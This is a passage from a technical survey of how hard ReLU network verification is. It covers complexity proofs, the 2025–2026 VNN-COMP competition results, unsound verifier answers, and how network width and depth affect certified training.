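Doubling the width multiplies the number of possible on-off patterns of the ReLUs by about 4 with two inputs, 32 with five and 1,000 with ten. When there are at least as many inputs as ReLUs, every pattern can occur, and each extra ReLU can double the number. How much harder a wider network is to verify therefore depends heavily on how many inputs can vary under the specification.

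Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) extend this count to deeper networks in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. Their algorithm first lists the regions created by the first hidden layer. Within each region, the inputs to the second layer are linear, so that layer's ReLUs also switch at flat boundaries and divide the region further. The algorithm continues layer by layer, then solves linear programs for each final region. With *h* hidden layers of at most *n* neurons, the running time grows roughly as *n* to the power *hd*, which is polynomial if both the depth and the input dimension *d* are fixed.

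Depth can greatly increase this bound. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified with Reluplex have five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers of 50. Each layer can divide a region into at most 2.4 million parts, so the bound for all six is about 2 × 10³⁸, compared with 2 × 10¹⁰ for a single layer of 300. But these are upper limits, and Reluplex usually needed far fewer splits, because a verifier can often rule out many regions at once.

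### Can the input dimension matter less?

A better algorithm might still avoid raising the width to a power that grows with the input dimension. Ideally, each extra input would multiply the running time by a constant without changing how it depends on width. Froese and colleagues show that such an algorithm is very unlikely to exist, even for networks with one hidden layer. They start with a graph whose nodes have *k* colors and ask whether it contains one node of each color such that an edge joins every two of them. The obvious method tries every combination, and the number of combinations grows as the number of nodes to the power *k*.

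Their network needs only *k* inputs, one per color. Each node has a number, and setting an input to that number chooses the node. No two pairs of numbers have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 5 and 11, so a few ReLUs can detect an edge from the sum of two inputs. The output gains at most one point for each properly chosen node and at most one for each pair joined by an edge. With three colors, the output reaches 6 if a suitable choice exists and never exceeds 5 otherwise.

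A verifier whose running time had an exponent that grew more slowly than the number of inputs would therefore solve this graph problem faster than researchers believe possible. The formal assumption is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and states that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Froese and colleagues conclude that listing the regions is essentially optimal in the worst case.

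The result doesn't apply to every property. Some applications require a layer to be injective, meaning it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella found an algorithm that checks this for a single ReLU layer with *d* inputs by searching at most (*d* + 1)ᵈ branches. For five inputs that is 7,776, however wide the layer is. But the number of branches still grows quickly with the number of inputs, and the larger team later showed that deeper networks lose this advantage.

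### Deep networks with one input

Low input dimension alone doesn't make verification tractable if depth can grow without limit. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (October 2026) that verification is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer. With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time. Its complexity with two or three neurons per layer remains open.

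The proof packs a list of true and false values into one number. The number has one base-4 digit after the point for each variable, with 1 for true and 3 for false. "True, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16, or 0.4375. A number whose first digit is 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. The gap between these ranges allows ReLUs, whose outputs change continuously, to distinguish the digits. Successive layers extract one digit at a time and record which clauses are true. Another part of the network, only two neurons wide, detects inputs that are not close to any valid code.

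The construction requires very precise arithmetic. Each digit takes two bits, and an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has 53 bits of precision, so it can encode only 26 variables. The theorem assumes exact fractions of any length, so it has little bearing on narrow networks that run on ordinary hardware, although separate hardness results cover networks with limited precision. The theorem does show that neither a narrow network nor a single input guarantees fast verification.

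### Random noise in the weights

All these proofs use carefully designed networks. If the hard cases depended on exact coincidences between weights, a little random noise might make them easy. The simplex method for linear programs, for example, can be very slow on specially constructed problems, but it is fast on average once a little random noise is added to their numbers.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, July 2026) tests this possibility mathematically. An adversary chooses a network whose weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, and each one then receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. The paper proves that if randomized algorithms cannot efficiently solve all the problems in NP, no sound and complete verifier can have a polynomial average running time for every network the adversary might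 choose, even with one hidden layer. This assumption is again stronger than P differing from NP.

The proof needs two kinds of formula that give clearly different maximum outputs. It is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. Soltanalian encodes each clause with four ReLUs, so that the maximum output is a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. For a formula with 600 clauses, the maximum is 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second. With the threshold at 190, noise can change the answer only if it moves the output by at least 10, which has a probability of less than one in 10³².

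The proof needs the wide gap because, if only one clause has to fail, the margin stays the same as the network grows while the noise affects more weights. In Soltanalian's calculations, the noise level at which the proof's guarantee held half the time fell from about 0.001 to below 0.00001 as such a network grew 128-fold. With the wide gap, that level hardly changed. Some hard networks are therefore fragile, but others remain hard under noise.

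### Networks that are easy to verify

Several kinds of network avoid the problem because of how they are built. In one kind, no weight is negative, so raising an input can never lower the output. If each input has its own range, the output is greatest when every input is at its highest value, so one run of the network finds the maximum. This works at any size, but such networks can only represent functions that never decrease.

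Input-convex networks are less restrictive. Their first layer can have any weights, but later layers multiply hidden values only by weights that are zero or positive. Finding the lowest output over a range of inputs is then a single linear program with no on-off switches. The program only has to keep each ReLU's output at or above both zero and the ReLU's input, because minimizing the network's output pushes these values down to the correct ones. Froese and colleagues also show that, for these networks, one version of the Lipschitz constant (the most the output can change per unit change of the input) takes polynomial time to compute.

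The highest output of an input-convex network can still be hard to find. If every edge in the graph network described earlier has a weight of 1, the network is input-convex and its minimum is zero. But when each input ranges from 0 to 1, as Soltanalian notes, its maximum is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the graph's nodes are split in two, and finding that number is a well-known NP-hard problem. Proving that an input-convex network's output stays above a threshold is therefore easy, but proving that it stays below a threshold can be hard.

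The difficulty of verification can depend even more on the question asked than on the network's architecture. If a network has no nonlinear functions, the standard verification problems can be solved in time polynomial in the network's size. But *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that, for the same networks, deciding whether small parameter errors could combine to cause an unsafe output is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Such errors can come from memory faults or imprecise analog chips. The problem is hard because unknown parameters are multiplied together across layers.

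Wurm also classifies how hard it is to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. A verifier must decide whether a single trigger works for all the inputs in question. Wurm proves that when each part of the trigger can take only a limited set of values, this problem is, under standard assumptions, harder than certifying robustness. A detector therefore could not, in general, solve this problem using a manageable number of robustness checks.

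### Worst cases and trained networks

None of these theorems sets a size above which verification fails. NP-completeness describes how the worst-case running time grows over an unlimited family of networks, not how long any particular network takes to verify, so it doesn't support a specific limit such as ten million parameters. The 11-ReLU network above belongs to a hard family, but a person can check its 16 true-or-false assignments by hand.

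The theorems also give little information about which networks training produces. The hard networks in the proofs encode formulas or graphs. Some competition benchmarks include networks of this kind, but most networks learn their weights from data. Training can also make verification easier, as certified training did in the experiments by Tjeng and colleagues. Soltanalian notes that the noise theorem doesn't rule out fast verification for trained networks with suitable margins or few unstable neurons.

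Katz and colleagues make a similar point about programs that solve logical formulas, which often perform well in practice despite the same worst-case hardness. But developers cannot promise that a complete verifier will finish quickly on every network, and someone could deliberately build a difficult one. Wurm cites Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network's trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find. That result covers networks a malicious developer could produce, whereas NP-completeness guarantees only that hard cases exist.

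## Competition results from 275 parameters to 138 million

Much of the evidence on how well verifiers do on trained networks comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held annually since 2020. The 2026 contest used 553 networks, including a drone controller with 275 parameters and an image classifier with 138 million. The best verifier settled every instance for both, but it settled fewer than two thirds of the instances for two vision transformers with at most 80,000 parameters each.

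### How the competition works

A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as 200 images for one classifier. Researchers propose benchmarks, and the teams that enter verifiers vote on them. Benchmarks with votes from at least half the teams count toward the main ranking, and the rest count toward a second one. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced a vote in late May and a tool deadline at the end of June, which gave teams about a month to tune their programs to the chosen benchmarks. VNN-COMP asks proposers to generate instances from a random seed, so teams may know the networks in advance without knowing the exact images.

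The organizers run all the tools on rented machines that cost the same. Most teams in 2026 chose one with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. This allows, for example, 1,080 instances with a limit of 20 seconds each, or 18 with a limit of 20 minutes.

A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and none for a timeout or an "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organizers check a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no such check for proofs, so they count a proof as correct unless another tool submits a valid counterexample to the same property. They then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

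### Results in 2025 and 2026

The organizers presented the latest results in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that *α*,*β*-CROWN won again, scoring 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main ranking and settling 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94 percent). Second place went to Vibecheck, a newcomer that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 instances, and the organizers found no wrong answers.

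These totals are a poor guide to the effect of size, because almost a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The table therefore gives the share of instances that the best sound verifier settled on individual benchmarks. All the figures are for *α*,*β*-CROWN except the 2026 figure for TinyImageNet, where Vibecheck settled one more instance. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small color photographs, and a ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that skip some layers.

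| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Settled, 2025 | Settled, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Logical formulas (SAT-ReLU) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
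| Rewritten networks (ReluSplitter) | 13,000 to 625,000 | 5 to 3,000 | 77.7% | 100% (different set) |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 89.0% |
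| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 100% | 95.2% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 100% |

The share of instances settled doesn't fall steadily as parameter count rises. Input dimension predicts it somewhat better. On every benchmark in the table with at most 100 varying inputs, the best verifier settled all the instances or all but one, even for networks with tens of millions of parameters. All the 2026 figures below 90 percent are for networks with hundreds or thousands of varying inputs. But the malware classifiers and VGG-16 also have thousands of inputs, so a high input dimension doesn't always prevent verification.

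Apart from ReluSplitter, whose set of instances changed, the largest gain between the two years was on the CIFAR-100 networks, where the share rose from 64.5 to 80 percent. Better software may not explain all of this gain, because the instances of many benchmarks change from year to year. On the sentence classifiers, for example, *α*,*β*-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances both times but found 433 true properties in 2025 and 418 in 2026, so the instances must have differed. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, also improved on the CIFAR-100 networks, from 56 to 68.5 percent, although the two competition reports list the same version of its code. The 2026 images may therefore have been easier.

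An instance also counts as settled when a tool finds a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the property. For the fully connected image classifiers in 2026, *α*,*β*-CROWN proved 25 properties and found counterexamples to 127. The traffic sign classifiers are binarized, which means that most of their weights can only be 1 or −1. *α*,*β*-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of their 45 instances in 2025 and 36 in 2026, and no tool proved any property in either year.

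### Why some huge networks were easy

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but most of their weights are zero because their proposer stacked a design with many separate paths into ordinary layers so that more tools could read it. The networks also have only two inputs, each between −2 and 2. A verifier can cut this square into smaller squares and bound the output on each, without splitting any ReLUs. SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches for the highest and lowest outputs, cannot prove anything, but it answered all 32 instances correctly in both years. Its success suggests that these questions are easy when only two inputs vary.

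The image generators have similarly few inputs. Each one takes five numbers, including the distance to a car, and draws a road scene. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to show that this estimate stays close to the requested distance. Some of these generators are vision transformers, and *α*,*β*-CROWN settled all 21 instances in 2025, so the transformer architecture alone can't explain the low share settled on the vision transformer benchmark, where all 3,072 inputs vary.

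The VGG-16 results are harder to explain by input dimension, since the network takes 150,528 input values. But some specifications let only one pixel vary, while others let the whole image vary. A convolutional filter covers only a small patch, so changing one pixel leaves most neurons in the early layers at fixed values, and the verifier has far less to bound. Proving that a change to one pixel cannot change the answer is also a much weaker guarantee than proving it for changes to the whole image.

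There are also only 18 instances. If *α*,*β*-CROWN could settle 85 percent of such problems, it would still settle all 18 about one time in 20. But the result does show that size alone doesn't rule out a proof. In 2026, four tools each proved at least 15 of the 18 properties, so the result doesn't depend on a single program.

Indoor object classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters had similarly good results, with 99 percent settled in 2026. Their specifications allow the camera to move by only about a hundredth of a millimeter or turn by less than a thousandth of a degree. All 5,376 input values may vary, but only slightly.

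### Why some small networks were hard

The network with 275 parameters combines a drone's controller, a model of how the drone moves, and a function used to show that the drone's flight is stable. Only *α*,*β*-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances in 2026. PyRAT, which came third overall, found eight counterexamples but proved none of the 68 true properties. But it proved 15 properties of VGG-16, which has about 500,000 times as many parameters.

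One likely reason is that each property of the drone network covers a whole band of possible states, whereas each property of VGG-16 covers only small changes to one image. The drone instances also had much shorter time limits, averaging less than half a minute each, compared with 20 minutes for the VGG-16 instances. PyRAT might have proved more about the drone network if it had also had 20 minutes per instance.

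The vision transformers are difficult to verify for another reason. A ReLU network multiplies values by weights that are fixed after training, but a transformer also multiplies values that both depend on the input, and it uses exponentials to decide how much each part of the image counts. A verifier has to approximate these operations as well as the ReLUs. The team behind *α*,*β*-CROWN had already made the benchmark easier by using only two or three layers and three attention heads (units that compare parts of the image) and replacing one standard component with a simpler one. Each color value may change by only one step out of 255.

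Architecture and size cannot explain the gap between the two ResNet benchmarks. The TinyImageNet network has about as many parameters as the larger CIFAR-100 network and three times as many inputs, but verifiers settled a larger share of its instances in both years. The tasks, training data and images all differ, and any of these could affect the result.

The results of SuperSimple, an entry meant as a baseline, show how much difficulty can vary for one fixed method. SuperSimple looks for counterexamples, then tries linear bounds with fixed and optimized slopes, and never splits a problem into cases. In 2026 it settled 99 percent of the instances for the malware classifiers, which have up to 1.5 million parameters, but only 49.5 percent for the 13,000-parameter collision-avoidance networks. It also proved none of the six true properties of control networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

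### Equivalent networks and logical formulas

ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, comes closer to a controlled experiment. It rewrites a network to make it harder to verify, turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function the network computes.

The sensor network can illustrate the principle. Suppose the readings are (0.5, 0.2) and each may move by 0.1. The difference *z* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ then lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so ReLU(*z*) is stable. But for every *z*,

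ReLU(*z*) = ReLU(0.3 + ReLU(*z* − 0.3) − ReLU(0.3 − *z*))

because the expression inside the outer ReLU always equals *z*. The two inner ReLUs are both unstable, since *z* can be above or below 0.3. The rewritten network gives the same output on every input, so any property that held before still holds. But the verifier now has two unstable ReLUs to approximate or split, where before it had none.

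In 2025, *α*,*β*-CROWN settled 171 of 220 ReluSplitter instances, or 77.7 percent, and PyRAT settled 35 percent. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks and gives tools three times as long on the rewritten ones, so these figures don't measure the effect of the rewriting. In 2026, the benchmark had only 120 instances, and both *α*,*β*-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them.

Rewriting also adds neurons, so the harder networks are slightly larger. But extra neurons don't necessarily make verification harder if they are stable, as in the padded sensor network. Difficulty depends on how a network computes its function, which the parameter count doesn't capture.

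The SAT-ReLU benchmark uses small networks designed to be hard to verify. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random logical formulas with up to 100 variables and encoded each one as a network with a single hidden layer, much as in the proofs of NP-completeness. Half the formulas are satisfiable, so half the networks have a counterexample. Because Manino knows the right answers in advance, the benchmark is also useful for detecting mistakes by verification tools.

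The networks have at most 35,000 parameters, but many tools could not prove the true properties. In 2025, PyRAT and nnenum each proved nine of 50, and NNV proved two. PyRAT improved to 39 in 2026, but NNV and its successor n2v proved none. Those two tools found all 50 counterexamples, so they could read the networks and failed only at the proofs. In the same contest, n2v proved 91 properties of the indoor object classifiers, which have up to 7.4 million parameters.

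*α*,*β*-CROWN settled all 100 instances in both years, so problems from a family that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable at this scale. The results don't show how quickly solving time would grow with longer formulas, because they group all the formulas together.

### How the choice of instances affects the results

Several benchmarks deliberately leave out easy instances. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, the proposers removed images for which a basic version of CROWN could prove robustness. For the vision transformers, they removed such images and also any for which an attack program found a counterexample. The 61.5 percent is therefore a share of the harder images that remained, and the share of all test images would be higher.

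A benchmark new in 2026 shows how large this effect can be. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University took six convolutional classifiers with certified training and ran *α*,*β*-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, it timed out on 5 percent of the 60,000 properties. Kaulen then chose 60 properties for the competition. Half had taken between 10 and 1,000 seconds, and almost a third had timed out. *α*,*β*-CROWN settled 63 percent of these 60, with an average time limit of six minutes per property. The same networks would therefore look much easier or harder to verify depending on which properties a researcher reported.

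The full test also compared standard and wider versions of the same design. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories. The allowed change to each color value is a fraction of that value's full range.

| Images and allowed change | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wider | Certified accuracy, standard width | Certified accuracy, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% | 66.0% | 60.3% |
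| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 34.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% | 27.8% | 28.4% |

In the first row, the wider network had more than twice as many timeouts as the standard one. Its lower certified accuracy could be entirely due to the verifier running out of time, rather than to lower robustness. If all the timed-out properties were true, certified accuracy would be 72.6 percent for the standard network and 74.6 percent for the wider one. In the second row, width made no difference to the timeouts.

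Other choices make large networks look easier to verify than they are. Proposers often shrink or simplify a network until current tools can handle it. The competition's object detector has a much smaller core than the original, and the CIFAR-100 benchmark keeps only two of the four networks it had in 2022. Participants then vote on what to include. A network that no tool can load is unlikely to be included, so the high scores for large networks come from a selected group. They cannot show that verifiers would do equally well on a typical network with 138 million parameters.

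Network size also varies with the task in these results. The smallest networks control machines, and their specifications tend to cover wide ranges of a few inputs. Most of the larger ones classify images, and their specifications allow small changes to thousands of inputs. Time limits, training and architecture vary too. The drone controller and VGG-16 differ in all of these ways, so the difference in their results cannot be attributed to the number of parameters.

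Current tools together may also be able to solve more instances than the best single tool can. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* reports that in the 2022 competition the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other could not.

### Wrong answers and unchecked proofs

All these percentages are reliable only if the proofs are correct, and some are not. In 2025, the organizers noticed that a counterexample could work on one machine and fail on another, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice. The strict check required a counterexample to break the property exactly when the organizers reran it, while the looser check let it miss by up to one millionth. The main benchmarks had 62 wrong answers under the strict check and 495 under the looser one. SobolBox gave 437 of the 495, and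 its developers had already described it as unsound when it claims that a property holds.

On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV came first under the strict check and last under the looser one. Under the strict check, it received credit for 190 proofs out of 200 instances, compared with 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples for *α*,*β*-CROWN. Under the looser check, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong. These results probably came from a method in NNV that tests a sample of inputs and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. NNV's developers use that method for larger networks, but the competition report doesn't identify which method NNV used on each benchmark. The looser check shows only that nobody submitted an accepted counterexample to the other 171 proofs, not that they are correct.

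SoundnessBench tests for this problem directly. The *α*,*β*-CROWN team designed it by training networks with counterexamples that ordinary attack programs have trouble finding. In 2025, all 50 of its properties were false by design. *α*,*β*-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved, and the verifier CORA reported 18 as proved. Both tools earned points for these answers under the strict check and were penalized for every one of them under the looser check.

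Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026. The input of a counterexample must now satisfy the specification exactly. If the network's output misses the required violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot be used to penalize another tool's proof, so two tools can both score with opposite answers to the same question.

Wrong answers, which include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, were still common in 2026, and many involved small networks. NeuralSAT had 94, 86 of them on the 4,000-parameter sentence classifiers. Most of nnenum's 58 were on the same benchmark. Agate, a new tool, had 955, largely because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. Even *α*,*β*-CROWN had one, on SoundnessBench.

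On the vision transformer benchmark in 2026, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while *α*,*β*-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could report "proved" every time with little risk of a penalty. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and settled only 24.5 percent of the CIFAR-100 instances. Its vision transformer proofs may be correct, but the competition does not test them well, so the table uses the lower figure.

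A better test would be for each verifier to write its proof in a form that a separate, simpler program could check. Researchers have begun to build verifiers that do this, and the organizers list it as a long-term goal for the competition. For now, claims about the hardest instances have the least independent support, because only one tool reports a proof and no other can confirm or refute it.

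## Experiments that change only width or depth

The competition's networks differ in task, training, architecture and specification as well as in size, so a cleaner test changes only a network's width or depth. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran this test on image classifiers in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* and worked out mathematically what to expect. In untrained networks, extra width and extra depth both make interval bounds looser. After training for provable robustness, however, wider networks usually had higher certified accuracy, while extra depth stopped helping at about seven layers.

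### Propagation tightness

Interval bounds are loose because they leave out the fact that different neurons depend on the same inputs. Propagation tightness measures how much this matters:

tightness = exact box radius ÷ layer-by-layer interval radius

The exact box is the smallest set of ranges that contains every possible output, and its radius is half the length of a range. A tightness of 1 means the interval bounds are exact, and a tightness near 0 means they are far too wide.

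Two layers without ReLUs are enough for an example:

*a* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, *b* = *x*₁ − *x*₂

*y*₁ = *a* + *b*, *y*₂ = *a* − *b*

Here *y*₁ always equals 2*x*₁, so if each input can move by 0.1, *y*₁ can move by 0.2. But the interval method gives a range of movement of 0.2 for each of *a* and *b*, and therefore 0.4 for *y*₁, so the tightness is 1/2.

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal. Multiplying an *n*-by-*n* Hadamard matrix by its transpose (the same grid with rows and columns swapped) gives *n* times the identity matrix. Suppose the weight matrices of a network's 2*m* layers alternate between such a matrix and its transpose. Each pair of layers multiplies every input by *n*, so the exact radius grows by a factor of *n*ᵐ. The interval method adds up *n* equal radii in every layer, so its radius grows by a factor of *n*²ᵐ. The tightness is therefore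 *n*⁻ᵐ.

| Width | Layers | Growth of exact radius | Growth of interval radius | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 1/32 |

A two-layer network of this kind would need a width of 32 to be as loose as the ten-layer network of width 2. But a network with low tightness isn't necessarily hard to verify. These networks are linear, so CROWN's linear bounds are exact for them at any size.

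### Width and depth before training

Training usually starts from random weights. When a neuron adds *n* terms with random signs, many cancel, so the total typically grows as the square root of *n*. The interval method adds the terms without their signs, so its radius grows in proportion to *n*. For two linear layers with normally distributed weights, Mao and colleagues prove that the tightness is about 1.25/√*n*, where *n* is the width of the layer between them. The tightness is about 0.056 at a width of 500, and making the layer four times as wide halves it.

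Depth has a much larger effect than width. The tightness of a network with *L* layers is at most the two-layer value raised to the power *L*/2 (with the exponent rounded down). A ten-layer network of width 500 would have a tightness below one in a million. ReLUs raise the tightness slightly, by a factor of about 1.4 in wide two-layer networks, because about half of them are off for any given input, which leaves fewer terms to add up. Mao and colleagues have formalized their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

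Calculating the exact box for a large ReLU network is as hard as verifying the network. The team therefore measured tightness for changes so small that no ReLU switches on or off, so the network is linear over that range. On a small digit classifier, they compared this estimate with the exact value from mixed-integer programming. The average error was at most 0.5 percent for pixel changes up to 0.05, and it was 2.2 percent for changes of 0.1.

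### Training with interval bounds

Certified training calculates the training error from bounds on the network's outputs. For each training image, the program computes intervals that contain the network's scores under every allowed change to the image. It then compares the lower bound for the correct answer with the upper bound for each wrong answer, and adjusts the weights to improve the gap between them. Interval training overestimates the worst-case error, whereas adversarial training can underestimate it because it relies on the inputs an attack finds.

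Training with tighter bounds usually produces worse networks, which researchers attribute to an objective that is less smooth and so harder to optimize. Most leading methods for ReLU networks therefore use looser interval bounds, but weaken their influence. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around an input that an attack has found. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial and interval objectives, and IBP-R adds a weak interval penalty to adversarial training.

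Mao and colleagues compared several methods on the same four-layer classifier for CIFAR-10. Each color value could change by 2/255 of its range. The accuracy figures for IBP-R come from earlier work.

| Training | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Pure interval | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

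Interval training made the bounds about 800 times as tight as adversarial training did, without changing the network's size. But the network with the highest certified accuracy had a tightness of only 0.033. The verifier uses better bounds and splits ReLUs into cases, so it can prove many properties that intervals alone cannot. It can compensate less for loose bounds when the changes to the input are larger. At 8/255, SABR and pure interval training both reached about 31 percent certified accuracy, with a tightness of at least 0.95, while IBP-R reached 27.9 percent.

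High tightness restricts what a network can compute. In a two-layer linear network, intervals are exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. With ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 input-output relationships can have freely chosen signs, and those determine the signs of the other 81.

### Wider and deeper networks after training

To test depth, Mao and colleagues used interval training on CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers. They recorded the share of training images that could be proved robust using intervals alone, a measure of how well each network could fit the data under this constraint. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell. Tightness dropped quickly up to seven layers and then rose, which suggests that training had to restrict the deeper networks more severely.

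They then kept the seven-layer design and varied its width from half to 16 times the standard. The share of provable training images rose as the network widened, though by less and less. Doubling the width of two neighboring layers quadruples the number of weights between them, so the widest network could have about a thousand times as many weights as the narrowest.

The team also used a complete verifier to measure certified accuracy on test images. The wider networks in the table are four times the standard width for MNIST and twice for the photographs.

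| Images and allowed change | Training | Standard width | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Interval | 98.10% | 98.23% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.20% | 98.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Interval | 93.26% | 93.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 93.38% | 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Interval | 55.85% | 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87% | 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Interval | 34.17% | 33.98% |
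| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Interval | 19.46% | 19.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% |

Certified accuracy rose in ten of the eleven comparisons. Only two of the gains are larger than half a percentage point, which is about as much as results can vary when researchers repeat the same training with different random seeds. But if width made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, ten or more rises would occur less than 1 percent of the time. These results contradict the simple form of the belief, since the same verifier usually proved slightly more about the larger network.

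A more recent comparison shows a less clear advantage for width. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched automatically for good training settings for five network designs on CIFAR-10. They kept the networks that no other network beat on both ordinary and certified accuracy. Wide seven-layer networks did very well overall, but more than half of the networks kept for the SABR training method had standard width, especially those with high certified accuracy. For two other training methods, the networks kept included a five-layer one.

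Kaulen and colleagues limited the verifier to 300 seconds per image, which they note may favor smaller networks. That fits the competition benchmark, where the wider network timed out more often at 2/255. Width may therefore make more properties true but each one slower to prove.

Interval bounds alone can make larger models look much less robust than they are. *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) reports that certified accuracy was 0.99 points below test accuracy for a model with four qubits and two layers, but fell rapidly in more complex models. In one case with a large gap between certified and test accuracy, an attack changed the accuracy by only 0.14 points, so loose bounds probably caused much of the gap.

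### Why width helps after training

A narrow layer combines many inputs into a few numbers. This can be harmless for individual images, because real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. If the data have only *k* independent directions of variation, a linear layer with *k* neurons can compress each image and the next layer can restore it perfectly.

The same compression enlarges boxes. Mao and colleagues analyzed data that lie along *k* random directions in a very high-dimensional input space. After compression and restoration, interval analysis gives a box with a radius about 0.64*k* times the original, and even the exact box is about 0.8√*k* times as large. With 100 directions, these factors are about 64 and 8. A layer as wide as the input could copy each value separately, which would keep the box the same size.

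Width makes the bounds looser before training because random weights don't take advantage of the extra neurons, but training can learn weights that do. Depth is harder to compensate for because the bounds start out exponentially looser as layers are added. The theory covers only linear networks, but it fits the results for ReLU networks, where accuracy rose with width even though tightness gradually fell.

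This benefit seems to depend on training with interval bounds. Mao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Boxi Wu and others on empirical robustness, in which wider networks had better ordinary accuracy but were less stable when their inputs changed.

### Networks of the same size

Changing only the training method has a much larger effect than changing the width. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) used adversarial training to produce a "teacher" network, then trained a "student" with the same seven-layer design on interval bounds and to match the teacher's internal features. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, with changes up to 2/255, the verifier proved the teacher robust on 1.2 percent of images and the student on 64.4 percent.

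Under a strong set of attacks, the teacher still classified 73.3 percent of the whole test set correctly and the student 70.7 percent, so the teacher was not easier to attack. The teacher may be robust on most images, but the verifier could prove this for very few of them within ten minutes each.

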